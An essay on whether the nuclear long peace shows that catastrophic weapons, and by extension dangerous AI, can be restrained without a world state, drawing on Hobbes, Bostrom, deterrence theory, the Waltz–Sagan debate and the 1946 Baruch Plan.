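# The nuclear long peace as evidence that catastrophic weapons can be restrained without a world state

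## The argument from nuclear restraint against a world state

The argument from nuclear restraint is a reply to the old claim that when several independent powers can each cause a catastrophe, only a world state can reliably stop them. A world state would be sovereign over all existing states. It would make rules for all of them, hold a monopoly on the weapons of war, and be able to force even the strongest to obey. People who reject the claim cite the history of nuclear weapons. The United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan in August 1945. Other governments then built their own, no world state followed, and nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since. Some people extend the argument to artificial intelligence (AI), reasoning that if governments could live with hydrogen bombs without a common ruler, perhaps they can live with dangerous AI in the same way.

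### Hobbes and the kings

Thomas Hobbes gave the claim its classic form in *Leviathan* (1651), though he was writing about individuals, not states. He argued that others can kill even the strongest person, by stealth or by banding together. People also want things they cannot share, so anyone who plants a field or builds a house has to expect that others may come in force to take it. The reasonable precaution is to subdue possible attackers before they grow dangerous.

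Hobbes assumed only that some people enjoy conquest and pursue it further than their safety requires. Because of them, people who "otherwise would be glad to be at ease within modest bounds" cannot survive for long by defense alone, so they must expand too. Hobbes called this motive diffidence, meaning distrust, and listed it with competition for gain and the pursuit of glory as a cause of quarrel. He thought promises were a weak remedy, since "covenants, without the sword, are but words." His solution was for everyone to hand their power to one person or assembly strong enough to punish whoever breaks the peace.

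Hobbes defined war as a known disposition to fight, lasting as long as there is no assurance to the contrary, just as foul weather is an inclination to rain over many days rather than a shower or two. By that standard, eighty years without a battle between great powers are not yet peace if the powers still aim missiles at one another.

Hobbes expected readers to doubt that such a condition had ever existed, so he offered kings as his example. Rulers have nobody above them, and so they stand toward each other "in the state and posture of gladiators," with guns on their frontiers and spies among their neighbors. Scholars of international relations call this condition anarchy, meaning that states have no common government, not that they live in disorder. Hobbes prescribed a common government for private persons but not for kings. Kings in this posture "uphold thereby the industry of their subjects,"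 he wrote, since people can farm and trade behind a guarded frontier. Their independence therefore does not bring the misery that independence brings to private persons.

Bull (1981), in *Hobbes and the International Anarchy*, gave two reasons why states could bear anarchy when individuals could not. First, states were less vulnerable than people. A person sleeps, falls ill and can die from one blow, whereas a state can keep up a defense that does not depend on any single member. War between states, as the Prussian theorist Clausewitz observed, came as a succession of blows with time to reconsider between them, and even a defeated state could recover. Second, states were unequally vulnerable, whereas Hobbes's argument requires everyone to be about equally easy to kill. A great power or an island had less to fear than a small country on the front line.

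Nuclear weapons weaken both reasons, because a large attack could be the single blow that Clausewitz thought impossible. Sætra (2022), in *A Hobbesian Argument for World Government*, concluded that Hobbes's exemption for kings no longer protects the system of states. Nuclear weapons arguably expose whole states to sudden death, Sætra wrote, and Hobbes cared about the safety of individuals, for whom the state is only an instrument. If a larger unit would protect them better, his premises favor the larger unit, even though he never proposed a world government himself. (Gregory Kavka had earlier worked out a specifically nuclear version of Hobbes's argument.)

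Bull had raised the same question and answered it differently. He granted that nuclear war might destroy a whole people, but observed that the danger had not pushed governments toward a contract of world government. Fear had instead "operated to freeze the nuclear powers in their state and posture of gladiators," and many people had come to see their shared vulnerability as a new guarantee of peace. This describes what states did and what people believed, but does not show that they were right.

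The condition attached to Hobbes's remark seems to have changed. A king's subjects could often keep up their industry even during a war, but the subjects of a nuclear state can do so only as long as there is no large nuclear war. They have done very well for eighty years. Whether anarchy is still bearable depends on how likely such a war is, which we cannot learn from Hobbes.

### Easy nukes and the case for concentrated control

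In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom restated the case for a world state to fit a world of rapid invention. He compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls are white (beneficial) or some shade of gray (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Nobody has drawn one so far, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than careful policy.

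His main illustration is a thought experiment called "easy nukes." A real atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both of which are difficult and expensive to produce. He imagines that the physicist Leo Szilard, who conceived the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, had instead discovered how to make a bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Secrecy would fail because other physicists would make the same discovery. A government could close its physics departments, but foreign scientists would continue the research. It could confiscate glass, but it would probably lack the political will until a few cities had been destroyed, and broken panes would still be easy to find. Eventually people would use the device out of hatred, for extortion, or out of curiosity.

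Bostrom uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for people who would act in ways that destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves, and whom the threat of punishment therefore does not stop. He thinks it plausible that they make up more than one in a million people, which would be over 8,000 in a population of eight billion.

The vulnerable world hypothesis generalizes from this case. If technology keeps developing, Bostrom suggests, it will eventually make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world has left what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition." By devastation he means at least 15 percent of the world's population dead, or world output down by more than half for over a decade. The default condition has three features:

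- States cannot police their own territory well enough to stop every individual or small group from doing something that nearly everyone condemns.
- No reliable mechanism solves coordination problems between states when their vital security interests are at stake.
- People and governments act from a wide range of motives, many of them self-interested, and the apocalyptic residual is somewhere among them.

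The idea is broader than anarchy in the usual sense, since it includes weak control over individuals as well as over states.

Easy nukes are dangerous because too many people can make them. Bostrom also describes a case, "safe first strike," in which only a few states have the weapons but each has a strong incentive to attack first. If submarines had been easy to track and nuclear weapons easier to destroy on the ground, neither superpower could have counted on a secure second strike, the ability to retaliate with devastating force after absorbing a nuclear attack. Only the side that attacked first would have survived, so two governments with no wish for war might each have rushed to start one out of the mutual fear Hobbes called diffidence. Better policing at home does not remove this danger. Bostrom's remedy is effective global governance, with inspectors to verify that every state has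 dismantled its weapons, or a global institution that keeps its own arsenal to guard against cheating.

He lists AI among the technologies that might create such a situation. In a race to build superintelligence (AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks), a leading developer might have to choose between launching a system before it is safe and giving up the lead to someone more reckless.

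Applied to AI, the argument is that if many actors can build something catastrophic, and some of them would misuse it or feel forced to deploy it, then someone has to concentrate control over it. Michael Nielsen (2025) thinks the basic danger comes more from the raw power superintelligence would confer, and from lower barriers to making other dangerous technologies, than from a machine that escapes its makers. Governments may also have limited time to act. Barnett (2026) warns in *The Closing Window* that the spread of hardware, better algorithms and the release of dangerous models could leave governments unable to restrain AI even if they decided to.

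Bostrom stops short of recommending a world state. He leaves open whether his hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to feel confident that it is false. He also concedes that a world government captured by a bad ideology might never permit the experiments that would reveal a better way. The concentrated control he has in mind covers only the few problems where failure would devastate civilization, and one sufficiently dominant superpower could provide it without a world state.

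### The reply in five premises

Spelled out, the reply from nuclear history goes like this:

1. Several independent states hold weapons that could cause a catastrophe.
2. Nobody has used these weapons in war since 1945, and the great powers have not fought each other.
3. Repeatable causes, not luck, explain this record.
4. Those causes worked without a sovereign.
5. Dangerous AI is similar to nuclear weapons in the respects that matter.

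Therefore states can restrain dangerous AI without a world state.

Nobody disputes premise 1. Nine states have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel, which does not publicly acknowledge its arsenal. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) puts the world total at 12,187 warheads in January 2026. Armed forces held about 9,745 of them for potential use, roughly 130 more than a year earlier. *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), a commentary from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), reports that 4,012 warheads were deployed with missiles and aircraft, including 2,100 to 2,200 on high alert. Russia and the United States own about 83 percent of the usable warheads. China has around 620 and is adding to them faster than any other state, and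 North Korea may have assembled about 60. The world total is far below the 1986 peak of some 70,000, but SIPRI expects the long decline to reverse in the coming years.

Premise 2 combines two facts that are easy to confuse: non-use, the absence of any nuclear attack in war since 9 August 1945, and the long peace, the absence of war between great powers since 1945. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025), the political scientist Graham Allison called the long peace the longest such period in modern history and credited it to the international order that American statesmen designed after the Second World War. Non-use and the long peace could each end without the other. Great powers could fight with only conventional weapons, or a nuclear state could drop one nuclear bomb on a small country that has none.

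The two may also have different causes. In May 2025 India attacked Pakistani air and missile bases that SIPRI judges probably have nuclear roles, and both governments then took steps to avoid escalation. Whatever kept that conflict from going nuclear did not prevent two nuclear-armed states from fighting.

The evidence also covers a shorter period than it seems to. Only the United States had the bomb until the Soviet test of 1949, and the only nuclear attacks in history happened during that monopoly. Evidence about several nuclear states restraining one another therefore covers about 77 years. The period is closer to sixty years for mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which two rivals both have a secure second strike and neither can attack and survive. Strategists widely believe that both superpowers had a reasonably secure second strike only by the mid-1960s.

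Much of the disagreement is about premise 3. In his Nobel lecture, *An Astonishing Sixty Years*, the economist Thomas Schelling (2005) called the absence of nuclear war a stunning achievement "or, if not achievement, what stunning good fortune." He recalled the novelist C. P. Snow's 1960 claim that thermonuclear war within the decade was a "mathematical certainty" unless the nuclear powers drastically cut their arsenals. Arsenals grew enormously, and no such war occurred. Snow was wrong to be certain, but the danger could still have been very high.

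Those who see the long peace as an achievement usually credit some mixture of deterrence, the nuclear taboo and arms control. Deterrence prevents an act by leading the actor to expect more harm than gain from it, either because it would bring retaliation or because it would fail. The nuclear taboo is a shared belief that using nuclear weapons is wrong or unthinkable, apart from any fear of retaliation. Arms control covers agreements in which rivals limit, inspect or give up weapons.

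On premise 4, no world state existed during these decades, but it is less clear that no one acted as a sovereign. Two superpowers dominated their allies for most of the period, and they may have imposed some of the restraint that, according to the reply, came from independent states.

Bostrom draws nearly the opposite lesson from the same history. Both superpowers accepted that annihilation was a real danger, and they could have reduced it substantially by getting rid of most of their weapons, but decades of effort produced only limited disarmament. He sees this as a collective action problem that the world failed to solve because it lacked strong global governance. His reading is compatible with every fact in premises 1 and 2, but it gives more weight than the reply does to the risk that states chose to keep running, and less to the absence of attacks.

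### Possibility, reliability and transfer

People use the nuclear record to support three claims of quite different strength.

The possibility claim is that restraint without a sovereign can happen. It needs premises 1 and 2 (the weapons and the record) and, from premise 4, only the fact that no sovereign existed. It hardly needs premise 3, because even a peace that was due to luck shows that such a peace is possible, although "restraint" is the wrong word if luck was the only cause. The claim is enough to refute anyone who thinks that armed powers without a common ruler are bound to destroy each other. It does not refute Bostrom, who counts real nuclear weapons as a gray ball, meaning a harmful invention that does not by default destroy civilization. His hypothesis concerns technologies not yet invented, and a civilization that survived nuclear weapons that are hard to make could still be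 destroyed by ones that are easy to make.

The reliability claim is that such restraint can be counted on for the long run. It requires premises 3 and 4 in full, so the causes of restraint must be of a kind that will keep operating, and they must operate without a sovereign behind them. A record without nuclear war cannot establish this alone. If the chance of nuclear war were one in a hundred every year, a stretch of 81 years without one would still occur about 44 percent of the time, and the chance of a war in the following century would be about 63 percent. The reliability claim is also the one that bears on Hobbes's argument, since peace in his sense requires assurance as well as the absence of battles.

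The transfer claim is that restraint would carry over to AI, and it adds premise 5. To argue only that states might get through the arrival of dangerous AI without a world state, it is enough to combine premise 5 with the modest premises of the possibility claim. Advising governments that they need not build a world state requires all five premises, because that advice depends on restraint being as reliable with AI as it was with nuclear weapons.

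Experts and officials regularly liken superintelligence to the bomb, according to an essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point on how appropriate the analogy is. How well it holds depends on what produced nuclear restraint. If the cause was fear of retaliation, then a state that falls behind in AI must still be able to hurt the leader. Proposals such as Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) would have rivals threaten sabotage for that purpose. If the scarcity of plutonium and enriched uranium mattered most, by keeping the number of nuclear states down to nine, then AI needs an ingredient that is about as scarce. Barnett's worry about spreading hardware and better algorithms bears on whether it has one. If a taboo was the main cause, then AI needs a prohibited act that everyone can recognize when it happens. A nuclear explosion is such an act, but it is hard to say what would count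 as "using" a superintelligence.

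## Deterrence theory and the case that mutual vulnerability prevents war

Hobbes thought peace required a sovereign to punish whoever broke it. Deterrence theorists argue that a state with a secure second strike can punish an attacker itself, without a world government, and that a rival that understands this has good reason not to attack. Such a state can also feel safe without weakening its neighbors, which removes the motive for war that Hobbes called diffidence, or fear of others. This account requires only that both governments want to survive and know what the other can do to them, even if neither means well or keeps covenants.

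### How small a risk is enough

Suppose that a government would gain 10 units of whatever it values if it attacked a rival and got away with it, and would lose 1,000 if the rival struck back. Write p for the probability of retaliation. On average the attack is then worth

10 × (1 − p) − 1,000 × p

which is below zero whenever p is more than 10/1,010, or about 1 percent.

A threat can deter even if the state making it would probably not carry it out. Once an attack has happened, retaliation looks pointless, since it cannot restore the lost cities and may provoke further strikes. An attacker might therefore count on the victim to give up. In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, the political scientist Kenneth Waltz (1981) answered that no government would risk its existence on such a guess. "Uncertainty of response, not certainty, is required for deterrence," he wrote.

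The result depends on the attacker's potential loss being far larger than the gain. If the attacker stood to lose only 20, the threat would need a probability of one in three, which may partly explain why conventional deterrence has worked so inconsistently. Steward (2017), in *Assessing the Uncertainty of Nuclear Deterrence*, reports that weaker countries started over 33 percent of the major conflicts of the twentieth century. (Threats to sabotage a rival's AI project would face the same problem if the damage were modest relative to the prize.) With nuclear weapons, even if the attacker's loss fell by half, to 500, a 2 percent chance of retaliation would still be enough.

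The example also assumes that a government loses nothing by staying at peace. Suppose instead that it expects to lose 500 unless it attacks, and thinks a successful attack would prevent that loss. Attacking then looks better than waiting as long as the chance of retaliation is below about 50 percent. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter imagined Soviet leaders in roughly this position, with their regime failing and a first strike as their last hope. Waltz objected that Wohlstetter had not explained how a nuclear strike could save anybody's regime, and that other states would take care not to make a nuclear power that desperate. Both points seem right about most imaginable cases, though the second depends on rivals knowing what would make a government that desperate.

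### When fear becomes a reason to attack

A government has to weigh the danger of retaliation, but it may also fear that the other side is about to attack, in which case waiting is dangerous too.

In Bostrom's "safe first strike" case, the fear of being attacked can give a country reason to attack first. Suppose a country would lose 1,000 units of value if the enemy struck first, but only 300 if it struck first itself, because it would destroy many of the weapons the enemy could retaliate with. If q is the probability that the enemy will otherwise attack, the country's expected loss is 1,000 × q if it waits and 300 if it strikes first. Striking first therefore gives the smaller expected loss when q is above 30 percent.

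Such fears can also reinforce each other. If one government learns that its rival is growing nervous, it has to raise its estimate of q, and the rival can foresee this and grow more nervous still. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) studied whether this "multiplier" effect could trap two rational players who both understood their predicament.

Now suppose that both sides keep their missiles where an attacker cannot find them, so that striking first cuts the loss only from 1,000 to 950. Striking first then lowers the expected loss only when q, the chance that the other side is about to attack, is above 95 percent. A false report or an angry speech might raise a government's estimate of q above 30 percent, but is unlikely to raise it above 95. Secure second-strike forces therefore keep the chance of retaliation high and let a frightened government wait.

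If mutual vulnerability prevents war, protecting one's own population is dangerous. The strategist Herman Kahn wanted the United States to build shelters and missile defenses so that it would suffer less if deterrence failed. Schelling thought it safer to stay vulnerable because, as Steward explains, a rival that sees defenses being built may attack before they are ready. The ABM Treaty, which limited missile defenses, fitted Schelling's reasoning.

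### Waltz and Jervis on secure arsenals

Waltz took the argument further than almost anyone. In his 1981 paper, subtitled "More May Be Better," he argued that the slow spread of nuclear weapons to more countries would make war less likely.

Waltz thought that most wars came from miscalculation. In 1914 Germany and France both hoped to win, although both believed their forces were about equal. Leaders could take such gambles because defeat would be distant and its damage limited. Leaders facing nuclear weapons do not need a close estimate of the enemy's strength, because the damage from a handful of warheads would outweigh anything they could win. In 1962 the US Tactical Air Command promised that it could destroy 90 percent of the Soviet missiles in Cuba but would not guarantee the rest. Waltz argued that the chance of a few missiles surviving is what deters an attack.

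Waltz argued that a deterrent force must meet three requirements. Part of it must appear able to survive an attack, its survival must not depend on firing early at what may be a false alarm, and it must be secure against accidental or unauthorized use. He believed that even poor countries could meet these requirements, since warheads are small and easy to hide. A minor power might deploy ten real weapons and ten dummies and let its enemies guess that it had more.

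He wrote of the nuclear peace that "we can never have a guarantee." He accepted that a small nuclear state might one day use its weapons, but expected the fighting to stop quickly and the great powers to stay out. He was therefore more optimistic that the long peace would last than that nuclear weapons would remain unused.

If both sides have a secure second strike, neither can win a war. In *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution* (1989), the political scientist Robert Jervis argued that this removed most of the reasons great powers had always competed. According to d'Ambruoso's *Long Live the (Nuclear) Revolution!*, a bigger arsenal should then give no extra leverage. Crises should become rare, because people usually mind a loss more than they enjoy an equal gain, so whoever defends the status quo will hold out longer than the challenger. Allies should matter less, since no realignment can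 tip the balance. *Just Like Yesterday?* (Avey 2023) adds that arms races and preventive war should also become pointless.

### The threat that leaves something to chance

Mutual vulnerability protects a homeland better than it protects anything else. Destroying Moscow over West Berlin would have been national suicide for the United States, so Soviet leaders might not have believed an American president who threatened it. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) proposed "the threat that leaves something to chance." Although a government cannot credibly threaten to start a nuclear war on purpose, it can take steps that make one more likely to start by mistake or through loss of control, and leave its rival to decide whether to keep going.

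In a hypothetical crisis, one side would lose 10 units by backing down, the other would lose 40, and either would lose 1,000 in a war. The first side should hold firm only while the risk of war is under 1 percent, but the second can tolerate up to 4 percent. If events push the risk to 2 percent, the first side gives way, and the side with more at stake wins without ordering an attack.

The 2 percent risk has to be real, because neither government would be frightened by a danger it knew to be fake. Ten such crises would carry a combined risk of about 18 percent, and over 35 a war would be slightly more likely than not. The figures are invented, but any real risk accumulates in the same way if governments keep taking it. Schelling's mechanism therefore explains how deterrence can prevent war, but it also weakens the claim that deterrence does so reliably.

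Even if governments could keep deterrence and remove the risk of accident, smaller wars might become more likely. The strategist Glenn Snyder argued in 1965 that if neither side can disarm the other, and both know it, "they will be less inhibited about initiating conventional war," and perhaps about using a few nuclear weapons. Scholars call this the stability-instability paradox, because stability between the large arsenals permits fighting at lower levels. President Eisenhower had raised the idea earlier, telling his National Security Council in May 1958 that someone had called mutual deterrence an umbrella for small wars, even in Europe, though he doubted it.

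Jervis answered that small wars can grow even when nobody wants them to. The long peace therefore depends on the danger of losing control, which deters conventional war as well as nuclear attack. Avey extends this reasoning, arguing that rational governments with perfect control over their forces could fight limited wars, fairly confident that they would stay limited. Perfect control would remove one route to nuclear war, but it would also remove one of the main reasons not to fight at all.

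He also offers a partial solution. The danger of losing control is low in peacetime and rises when armed forces go on alert, which is also when leaders discover the effects of their own orders and become frightened. Nobody then has to create risk on purpose, and the risk is highest during short periods when leaders are paying attention. Avey finds some support in the Kargil War of 1999 between India and Pakistan. The location of the fighting, India's command arrangements and the clear limits on both sides kept the danger of unintended escalation low, and a war did break out. India declined to widen it, partly for fear of how Pakistan's forces might respond. Avey calls the argument preliminary, and one short war is weak evidence, but if he is right, the risk per year could be well below what Schelling's contests suggest.

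### Organizations that do not behave like cautious people

Waltz's argument assumes that each state behaves like a single careful person. The political scientist Scott Sagan, who debated Waltz in a joint book also called *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, thought this was the basic mistake. Military organizations control nuclear weapons, and they have their own routines and biases. Officers may favor preventive war or neglect measures to keep their forces secure, and complicated weapons systems produce accidents and false alarms. All three of Waltz's requirements could therefore fail even in a country whose leaders badly want to survive.

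Waltz replied that new nuclear states would have every incentive to look after their weapons, and that soldiers are often more cautious than civilians. He also argued that deterrence does not need rational rulers, as long as they dislike catastrophic risks. This is a fair answer to people who worry about mad dictators, but it largely misses Sagan's concern that governments would not get the safe arsenals they wanted.

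The historian Marc Trachtenberg replied more convincingly that careful design can correct such faults, at least in principle. But the requirements conflict. As Avey points out, steps that make weapons easier to use or harder to destroy also raise the risk that someone will fire them without a decision from the top. For example, a force that must survive the loss of the capital needs officers elsewhere who can launch it.

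Arms Control Wonk's *Kenneth Waltz* (2009) describes the debate between Waltz and Sagan as an unfair fight, because Sagan has to be right just once and Waltz has to be right every time. That is true if the claim is that deterrence will reliably prevent nuclear war. But the decades that have already passed are enough to show that nuclear weapons can be restrained without a world state.

### Why nuclear rivals kept competing

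The superpowers kept building weapons, courting allies and looking for an advantage after both had secure arsenals. If those arsenals made them safe, they should have stopped competing. Providence (2020) quotes the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, who ask in *The Myth of the Nuclear Revolution*, "If nuclear-armed countries are fundamentally secure from attack, why don’t they act accordingly?"

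Lieber and Press answer that this security was never as solid as Jervis and Waltz supposed, though Waltz had called the balance of terror "indestructible." They argue that states struggle to build a force that can survive any attack, and may later lose it, because better sensors, more accurate missiles and now artificial intelligence help an attacker find weapons that used to be hidden. In the earlier example, such advances reduce the first striker's losses from 950 back toward 300. A small, exposed arsenal may deter an attack in peacetime but attract one during a war, when a risky first strike starts to look better than waiting.

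In *The Revolution that Failed* (2020), Brendan Green uses declassified records from the Nixon, Ford and Carter administrations to argue that American officials could not be sure Soviet leaders regarded a nuclear war as unwinnable. Carter came to office hoping to rely less on nuclear weapons, but he competed anyway because he feared that Moscow would think it had gained an edge and press harder. In *Nuclear Reactions* (2021), Mark Bell found that getting the bomb often gave countries more freedom to pursue aims they already had, and he argues that a stronger nuclear posture emboldened Pakistan before Kargil. Others say that nuclear weapons also emboldened Russia to invade Ukraine.

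All these critics accept that nuclear weapons have made major war between their owners less likely, so the dispute doesn't undermine the possibility claim. It does weaken the reliability claim, especially if Lieber and Press are right that a secure second strike is a technical condition that an opponent's engineers can undo. That may be hard to do. Avey cites work by Christopher Clary showing that mobile missiles remain difficult to find, and a state that feels exposed can add to its forces, as China is doing. But Avey also sees a problem with the critics' concession, because if Jervis's theory was wrong about arms races, alliances and crises, it is not obvious why anyone should trust it about war.

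d’Ambruoso thinks the theory has held up where it matters most. He grants that crises have been more common than Jervis expected and that both superpowers built far more than they needed. He puts this down to slow learning, since leaders had thousands of years of other habits to overcome. American planners prepared to win a nuclear war, and still no president chose to fight one. For d’Ambruoso, each leader who rejected the theory and nevertheless held back is a hard case that deterrence passed.

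D'Ambruoso also disputes the claim that larger arsenals win crises. The political scientist Matthew Kroenig compares an unequal nuclear standoff to a game of chicken between a small car and a large one, in which the small car is more likely to swerve. Schelling's arithmetic gives Kroenig some support, since a government that would lose 500 in a war instead of 1,000 can tolerate twice the risk. D'Ambruoso answers that the small car can still do unacceptable damage, so past a certain level of danger no realistic political prize is worth the collision. His answer seems right about actually going to war, but it is less convincing about who gives way before the danger gets that high.

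His main test is the Korean crisis of 2017. Donald Trump and Kim Jong Un traded threats, North Korea had reasons to use its weapons early, and the American government probably considered a limited strike. The crisis ended with a summit and little practical change. He expected a small, vulnerable state to find it easy to make its nuclear threats believable, but North Korea had to work hard to persuade the Americans.

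The revised theory fits the record better than the original, partly because it rules out less. It allows for governments that race to build weapons, plan for victory and provoke crises, so little short of a large war would count against it. As d'Ambruoso acknowledges, if leaders learn restraint mainly by frightening themselves, each new leader may have to learn it the same way.

### Other causes that would leave the same record

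The calculations show that fear can keep the peace between states that have no common ruler. They cannot show that fear caused the long peace, because someone has to supply the values for gains, losses and probabilities, and because other causes could have produced the same peace.

Waltz credited the postwar peace to two changes, nuclear weapons and the shift from several great powers to two. With only two, he argued, each knew who its enemy was and could judge the balance of power without guessing what allies would do. Because the changes came at almost the same time, it is hard to tell from the Cold War alone how much each contributed. A world with China as a third major nuclear power still has nuclear weapons but no longer has the two-power balance.

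*Navigating the new nuclear age*, by Reja Younis in Engelsberg Ideas, adds luck, the character of the leaders, and the possibility that neither superpower was unhappy enough with the existing order to want a war. Younis writes that American leaders hardly considered a first strike in the late 1950s and early 1960s, even when they could have launched one. In the terms of the first example, the gain from attacking may have been close to zero, and a threat of annihilation isn't needed to deter a government that has nothing to gain.

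Kahn compared deterrence to a building, which an engineer has to design for hurricanes and vandals as well as for a pleasant June day. If the superpowers never much wanted what they could have won by fighting, the decades without a war between them are weaker evidence of how deterrence would perform against a government that did.

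## The case that nuclear weapons require a world state

Advocates of a world state can accept that fear of retaliation kept the superpowers from fighting. They object that this fear must keep preventing war for as long as states have nuclear weapons. The novelist Martin Amis put the necessary period at "roughly between now and the death of the sun," a line the historian Campbell Craig quotes in *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* (2008).

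### From Hobbes's individuals to nuclear states

Several writers had suggested that Hobbes's case for a sovereign now applies to nuclear-armed states. The philosopher Gregory Kavka named this the "Nuclear World Government Argument" in *Nuclear Weapons and World Government* (1987). Spelled out, it has four premises:

1. As long as states have nuclear weapons and no common government, they are in danger of destroying one another.
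2. Neither treaties nor deterrence can remove the danger, because nobody can enforce the treaties and deterrence may fail.
3. A world government that could enforce its laws on every state would remove it.
4. Life under that government would be better than life with the danger.

Therefore states should set one up.

Hardly anyone denies the first premise, though Waltz thought the danger small. He would have replied to the second that deterrence works well enough without a world government. The third is less obvious than it looks, because governments sometimes lose control of their territory, and the two sides in a world civil war might fight for control of the weapons the world state had collected.

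Immanuel Kant would have rejected the fourth. He feared that a world state could become a tyranny with no remedy. Foreign armies can remove an ordinary tyrant, and the tyrant's subjects can try to flee abroad, but neither would be possible under a world state. Craig replies that Kant was writing in the eighteenth century, when war could not kill everyone and so was easier to accept as the alternative to a world state.

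Kavka did not endorse the conclusion. In a book published the same year, he judged world government unrealistic and one-sided disarmament unacceptable. He thought deterrence was morally permissible as long as governments were sincerely pursuing mutual disarmament. He doubted whether states could ever create a world government, a question that none of the four premises addresses.

### Arsenals plus anarchy

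Craig argues in *Solving the Nuclear Dilemma* (2018) that a nuclear war will eventually happen, because several sovereign states have thermonuclear weapons and no authority can stop those states from using them. Scholars usually define anarchy as a condition in which major war is possible, and he reasons that anything that stays possible for an unlimited time will happen sooner or later.

He considers the remedies that would leave anarchy in place and finds none of them permanent. Careful management of deterrence only freezes the present situation. If people come to regard nuclear weapons as barbaric, they could later change their minds. In his 2008 essay, he is equally doubtful about a technical solution, since cheap decoys can defeat missile defenses and no American president could be sure that a first strike had destroyed every enemy weapon.

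The argument is weakest where it moves from "possible" to "eventual." A constant yearly chance of war, however small, adds up to near certainty over time, but a chance that keeps shrinking fast enough does not. Craig's best answer is probably his point about changing minds. Under anarchy, nothing guarantees that a low risk will stay low, so recklessness can raise it again even after a century of growing safety.

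That answer also creates a problem for Craig, because a world state would have to last until the death of the sun too, and any constant chance that it breaks up in civil war accumulates in the same way. The choice is then between two risks of unknown size. Craig may be right that the world state's risk is smaller, but he can't establish that from the definition of anarchy.

He takes his definition of a world state from the international relations theorist Alexander Wendt, who built on the sociologist Max Weber's account of the state. Wendt's world state has four features: it is sovereign over the nations of the world, it has a monopoly on force, those nations regard that monopoly as legitimate, and it can act as a single agent, unlike an assembly whose members act separately.

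Craig cares most about the monopoly and whether the existing powers accept it. If member states kept their own nuclear weapons, one of them would eventually defy the world government, which would then have to back down or fight a nuclear war. Wendt calls this problem "unauthorized violence by rogue Great Powers." The European Union has a mild form of it, since its institutions could not stop Britain from joining the invasion of Iraq.

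A world state might have limited powers. Wendt's could leave local politics and culture alone as long as it could prevent war. Cheneval, writing in the journal *Existenz*, wants to transfer only the governance of nuclear weapons to a supranational body, without creating a general world government. But even that body would have to be able to find and seize a hidden bomb in a country the size of Russia or the United States. It would need forces that could defeat a great power, or nuclear weapons to threaten one with.

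Wendt also thinks a world state will come whether or not anyone seeks it. Peoples want others to recognize their independence, and in his view only a world state can guarantee that recognition against stronger powers. Wars would speed its arrival by showing people the harm anarchy does. This is hard to reconcile with nuclear weapons, because a nuclear war might leave too few survivors to form a world state.

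### The plans of 1946

After Hiroshima, Albert Einstein, University of Chicago president Robert Hutchins and other prominent figures argued that nuclear weapons required a world state. Their slogan was "one world or none." *Stillborn Leviathan* (2026) recounts that they saw war as the inevitable result of what the writer Emery Reves called "non-integrated sovereignties in contact." Governments seriously considered central control of the bomb only once, in the year after World War II.

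The physicist Niels Bohr had been urging international control since 1944, and in late 1945 President Truman agreed to commission a plan from the State Department. Early in 1946, the resulting Acheson-Lilienthal report, named after the diplomat Dean Acheson and the public administrator David Lilienthal, proposed international agencies that would inspect every country and regulate all atomic energy. The United States would gradually hand over its atomic materials, facilities and know-how to a new United Nations commission.

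The order of the steps favored the Americans. The Soviet Union would have to admit inspectors, most of them from the West, and stop any atomic work while the United States still had its bombs. Soviet leaders would then have to trust a Western-dominated organization to take those bombs away. Craig, who co-wrote a history of the period with Sergey Radchenko, believes Stalin would never have agreed.

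Truman's government also backed away. In February 1946 a radio reporter revealed that Soviet spies had penetrated the American atomic project. Truman and his advisers now feared giving up the bomb and then discovering that the Soviets had secretly built one. The Joint Chiefs of Staff held that even a "99% guarantee" against cheating would not be enough.

Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present a plan, and Baruch took a harder version to the United Nations in June. Under the Baruch Plan, the United States would hand over nothing until a complete inspection system was working. The Security Council would act against any country caught with an atomic project, and no permanent member could veto the punishment. Stalin had such a project, and he knew that the Americans knew about it. Signing would have given the Council legal grounds to attack his country. The Soviet Union abstained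 in the final vote late that year, which allowed Washington to blame Moscow for the plan's failure. Craig thinks this was the plan's purpose.

Craig concludes that neither government would disarm unless it was certain the other had too, and that only a world government could have provided that certainty. The timing helps his case because one country had a few crude bombs and the other had none, so each had less to give up than at any time since.

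Nobody offered either government a world state, so the episode does not show that either would have accepted one. Stalin wanted to know who would command the inspectors, and he would have had more reason to ask that about a body with a monopoly of force. If the Baruch Plan was meant to fail, its failure is also weak evidence of what a fairer offer might have achieved, though Craig doubts that any offer would have worked.

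A world state could not have formed the way most earlier states did. The political scientist Daniel Deudney (2016), in *On Wells, World Government, and Our Possibly Dystopian Space Future*, describes two traditional routes, in which one group conquers its neighbors or several groups unite against an outside enemy. The whole world has no outside enemy. Conquest was still imaginable while only the United States had the bomb, and Craig's 2008 essay reports that the philosopher Bertrand Russell once argued for war on the Soviet Union as the only way to get a world government. Once rivals can destroy each other, neither can expect to conquer the other. Deudney sees a paradox in nuclear weapons, which make it necessary to leave anarchy but also block the usual way of doing so.

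The remaining route to a world state is agreement. The political theorist Hans Morgenthau dismissed world government in the 1940s. In 1957 he told a Senate subcommittee that effective general disarmament "is tantamount to the establishment of a world government," and by 1960 he thought only a world state could end the nuclear danger. Yet he could not recommend trying to build one, because he believed that the superpowers would not disarm until they had settled their contest for power, and that they could not settle it by negotiation. After the Cuban crisis of 1962, both governments relied on mutual assured destruction, which required much less of them than a world state would have. Deterrence may therefore have made a world state less likely by making it easier to live without one.

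### Deudney's union without a ruler

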